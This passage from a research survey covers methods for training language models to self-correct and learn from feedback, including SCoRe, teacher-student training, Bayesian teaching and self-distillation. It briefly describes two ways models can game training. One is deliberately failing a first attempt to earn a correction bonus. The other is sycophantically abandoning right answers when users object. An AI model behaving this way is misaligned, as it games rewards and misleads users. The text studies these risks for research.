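Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts leads to the same habit. A model can earn the full reward by learning to revise, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe discourages repetition in two stages:

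1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer and a penalty if its first answers drift away from the original model's. It therefore has to earn the reward by changing its second answer.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second stage's total is

Reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

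If α is 2, a model's total is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, 0 for keeping a wrong one and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, although a model then gets the highest total by answering wrongly at first and correcting itself. This could encourage models to fail the first attempt deliberately, but that probably did not happen on mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy rose. The improvement between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage of training, and to 2.6 without the bonus.

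SCoRe's main result on mathematics is a 15.6-point gain in self-correction. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from its first attempt to its second, while the trained model's rose by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Self-Refine's prompts had already prevented most of these harmful changes without any training.

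The gain on code more clearly came from finding mistakes better. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, while the original model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. The trained model corrected wrong programs on 15.2% of all tasks, compared with 7.9% for the original.

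### Practising with corrections

Liu and colleagues trained small models to make up to five attempts at a mathematics problem, with only a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way solved 88.5% of test problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-answer training. On MMLU, a general exam that was not part of the training, the share solved within five attempts rose from 66.8% to 85.2%.

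Much of the gain on the MMLU exam may come from eliminating wrong options, because each question has only four and the model had five attempts. On HotpotQA, which has no options to eliminate, the score rose less, from 19.5% to 26.6%.

*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion from experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues' model also gained only 2.3 points on GSM8K, where single-answer training had already brought it to 93.0%.

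Two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind used more informative feedback. In their method, a "student" model attempts a problem and a "teacher" comments on each wrong answer. The teacher can be a copy of the same model, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution or test results. The teacher must help without revealing the answer, and the student earns a reward only if it solves the problem within the allowed number of turns.

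Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, with up to four turns per problem. The model did about as well on its first attempt at new problems as a model trained on single answers, then pulled further ahead with each round of feedback, for up to ten turns. The advantage remained when the other model got four times as many attempts per problem during training, so extra practice does not explain it.

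The skill also carried over between subjects. The model trained on mathematics became better at using test results to fix programs, and a model trained on code became better at using feedback on mathematics. Cook and colleagues then tested models on mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. The original model solved 62.7% of these, a model trained on single answers solved 63.7%, and the model trained with a teacher solved 69.9%.

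A model could improve over several turns just by not repeating its wrong answers. For a better sign of learning, Cook and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer after each of the teacher's comments. This probability tended to rise over the conversation in a model trained on successful conversations, but showed no clear trend in the original model. This suggests that the trained model was using what the comments said.

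Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied the method to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. After training on difficult mathematics, Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at solving new problems with a teacher's help. The table shows scores on some of their other tasks.

| Task | Teacher present | Original model | Single-answer training | Training with a teacher |
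|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | Yes | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Yes | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | Yes | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Sorting words into groups | No | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Mazes | No | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Decoding circuits | No | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Editing code (Aider) | No | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Transfer to ten tasks without a teacher was uneven. The average gain over the original model was about five points, but most of it came from word groups, mazes and circuits. The other seven tasks changed by about one point on average. Code editing got worse, although one might expect practice in correcting mistakes to help.

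Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. At test time, the model commented on its own attempts and revised them. It did better with its own comments than with those of a teacher that had the answer, so a model can keep some of the benefit of feedback when it no longer has a teacher.

### Imitating an ideal updater

A correction can also be evidence about something the model can't observe directly, and the model then has to decide how much to change its estimate. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure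 time.

An ordinary program, the Bayesian Assistant, can solve this problem exactly. It starts by giving equal probability to 624 possible sets of preferences and updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule after every choice. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate its recommendations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds, and, for comparison, fine-tuned other copies on recommendations that were always right. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 2 9B. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy on flights.

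| Training | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels, after round 5 | Online shopping, after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Always-right recommendations | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tasks. The Bayesian Assistant itself reached 81% on flights, and people improved from 39% to 47%.

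Imitating the Bayesian Assistant's guesses probably worked better than imitating right answers because the guesses show what someone should conclude from the evidence so far. The right answers depend on the user's preferences, which nobody can know after one choice.

The models trained only on flights, so the other two tasks test transfer. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but the shopping task uses descriptions of real products and has no short list of possible preferences. Improvement on the shopping task is good evidence of a more general skill. But the models were learning about users rather than themselves. To apply the method to self-assessment, researchers could train a model to imitate success rates that a program calculates from the model's own record.

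Models without this training did not improve meaningfully when asked to reason step by step or given 30 rounds instead of five. Accuracy was generally higher, however, when a model stated its beliefs about the user and an ordinary program used them to choose the flight.

### Storing the lesson in the weights

Distillation from feedback instead aims to train a model to give the improved answer straight away, without needing the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to make its first answer resemble the second answer it writes after reading comments.

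Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid generating a second answer. Their method, SDPO, has the model reread its first answer with the feedback in its context. For each token y, with question x, feedback f and the answer so far y₍before₎, the training signal is

Signal = log p(y | x, f, y₍before₎) − log p(y | x, y₍before₎)

A negative signal means the token looks worse given the feedback, and training makes it less likely. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should be excluded. The signal was strongly negative only where the code set the end of the range. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have penalised every token equally.

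SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 131 programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses only the score, reached 41.2%, a level SDPO reached with a quarter as many attempts. However, training and scoring appear to have used the same problems, with half of the tests visible during training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, but it is weak evidence of how either method would do on new problems. On science questions and tool use, where the researchers tested on separate questions, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

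Several results suggest that distillation works only as well as the model can already use feedback:

- SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank in smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.
- Error messages alone brought Qwen3-8B to 39.9% after 60 training steps, and its own successful solutions alone to 42.6%. Together they brought it to 48.3%.
- Adding the failed attempt to the feedback lowered this to 44.5%. Before training, it also made the model reproduce the same test result 30% of the time instead of 10%, much like the repetition that failed attempts cause in an agent's context.

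The form of the feedback also affects how well training works. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that training with comments that followed the model's own steps led to scores 5.27 points higher than training with a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution takes a different route, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps.

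Feedback does not always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model with 120 billion parameters scored 26.3% on a code-optimisation benchmark after SDPO with test results as feedback, and 30.4% after SDPO without them. The gap is small compared with the variation between runs, but the model scored higher without test results in all three.

### Cost and durability compared with scaffolding

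Hübotter and colleagues compared updating a model's weights after each failed attempt at a single problem with keeping the earlier attempts in its context. On very hard programming problems, the model found solutions equally often with a third as many attempts when its weights were updated. The comparison counts attempts, not total computation, and each update adds some computation.

Kumar and colleagues compared revision with simple voting, using 32 answers per problem. Voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the answers for revisions by the SCoRe model raised it by 10.5 points. This comparison counts the computation needed to answer but not to train the model, and training is worthwhile only if people use the model enough.

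Training lessons into a model's weights can weaken its other abilities. After SDPO training, Qwen3-8B's average on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4%, a smaller drop than after GRPO. A false lesson in the weights would also be harder to remove than a bad entry in a memory or playbook, which a developer can delete.

### Do trained models accept false corrections?

In the DeepMind and "try again" methods, the conversation ends as soon as the model is right, so every objection it receives during training is justified. It is never penalized for always changing its answer. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that their training might encourage sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) but leave the question open.

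*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version did so. When the user also suggested a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

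*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one way to test the trained models, which is to challenge their answers with convincing invented evidence. The evidence supports a wrong answer when the model was right, and the right answer when the model was wrong.

SCoRe comes closest to passing such a test, because its instruction suggests a possible error even after a right answer. After reading this instruction, the original model changed 30% of its right answers in mathematics to wrong ones, while the trained model changed 2%. But the instruction doesn't propose a wrong answer, as a mistaken user might. Training with a teacher could cover that case if the teacher sometimes argued against a right answer and the student was rewarded for keeping it.
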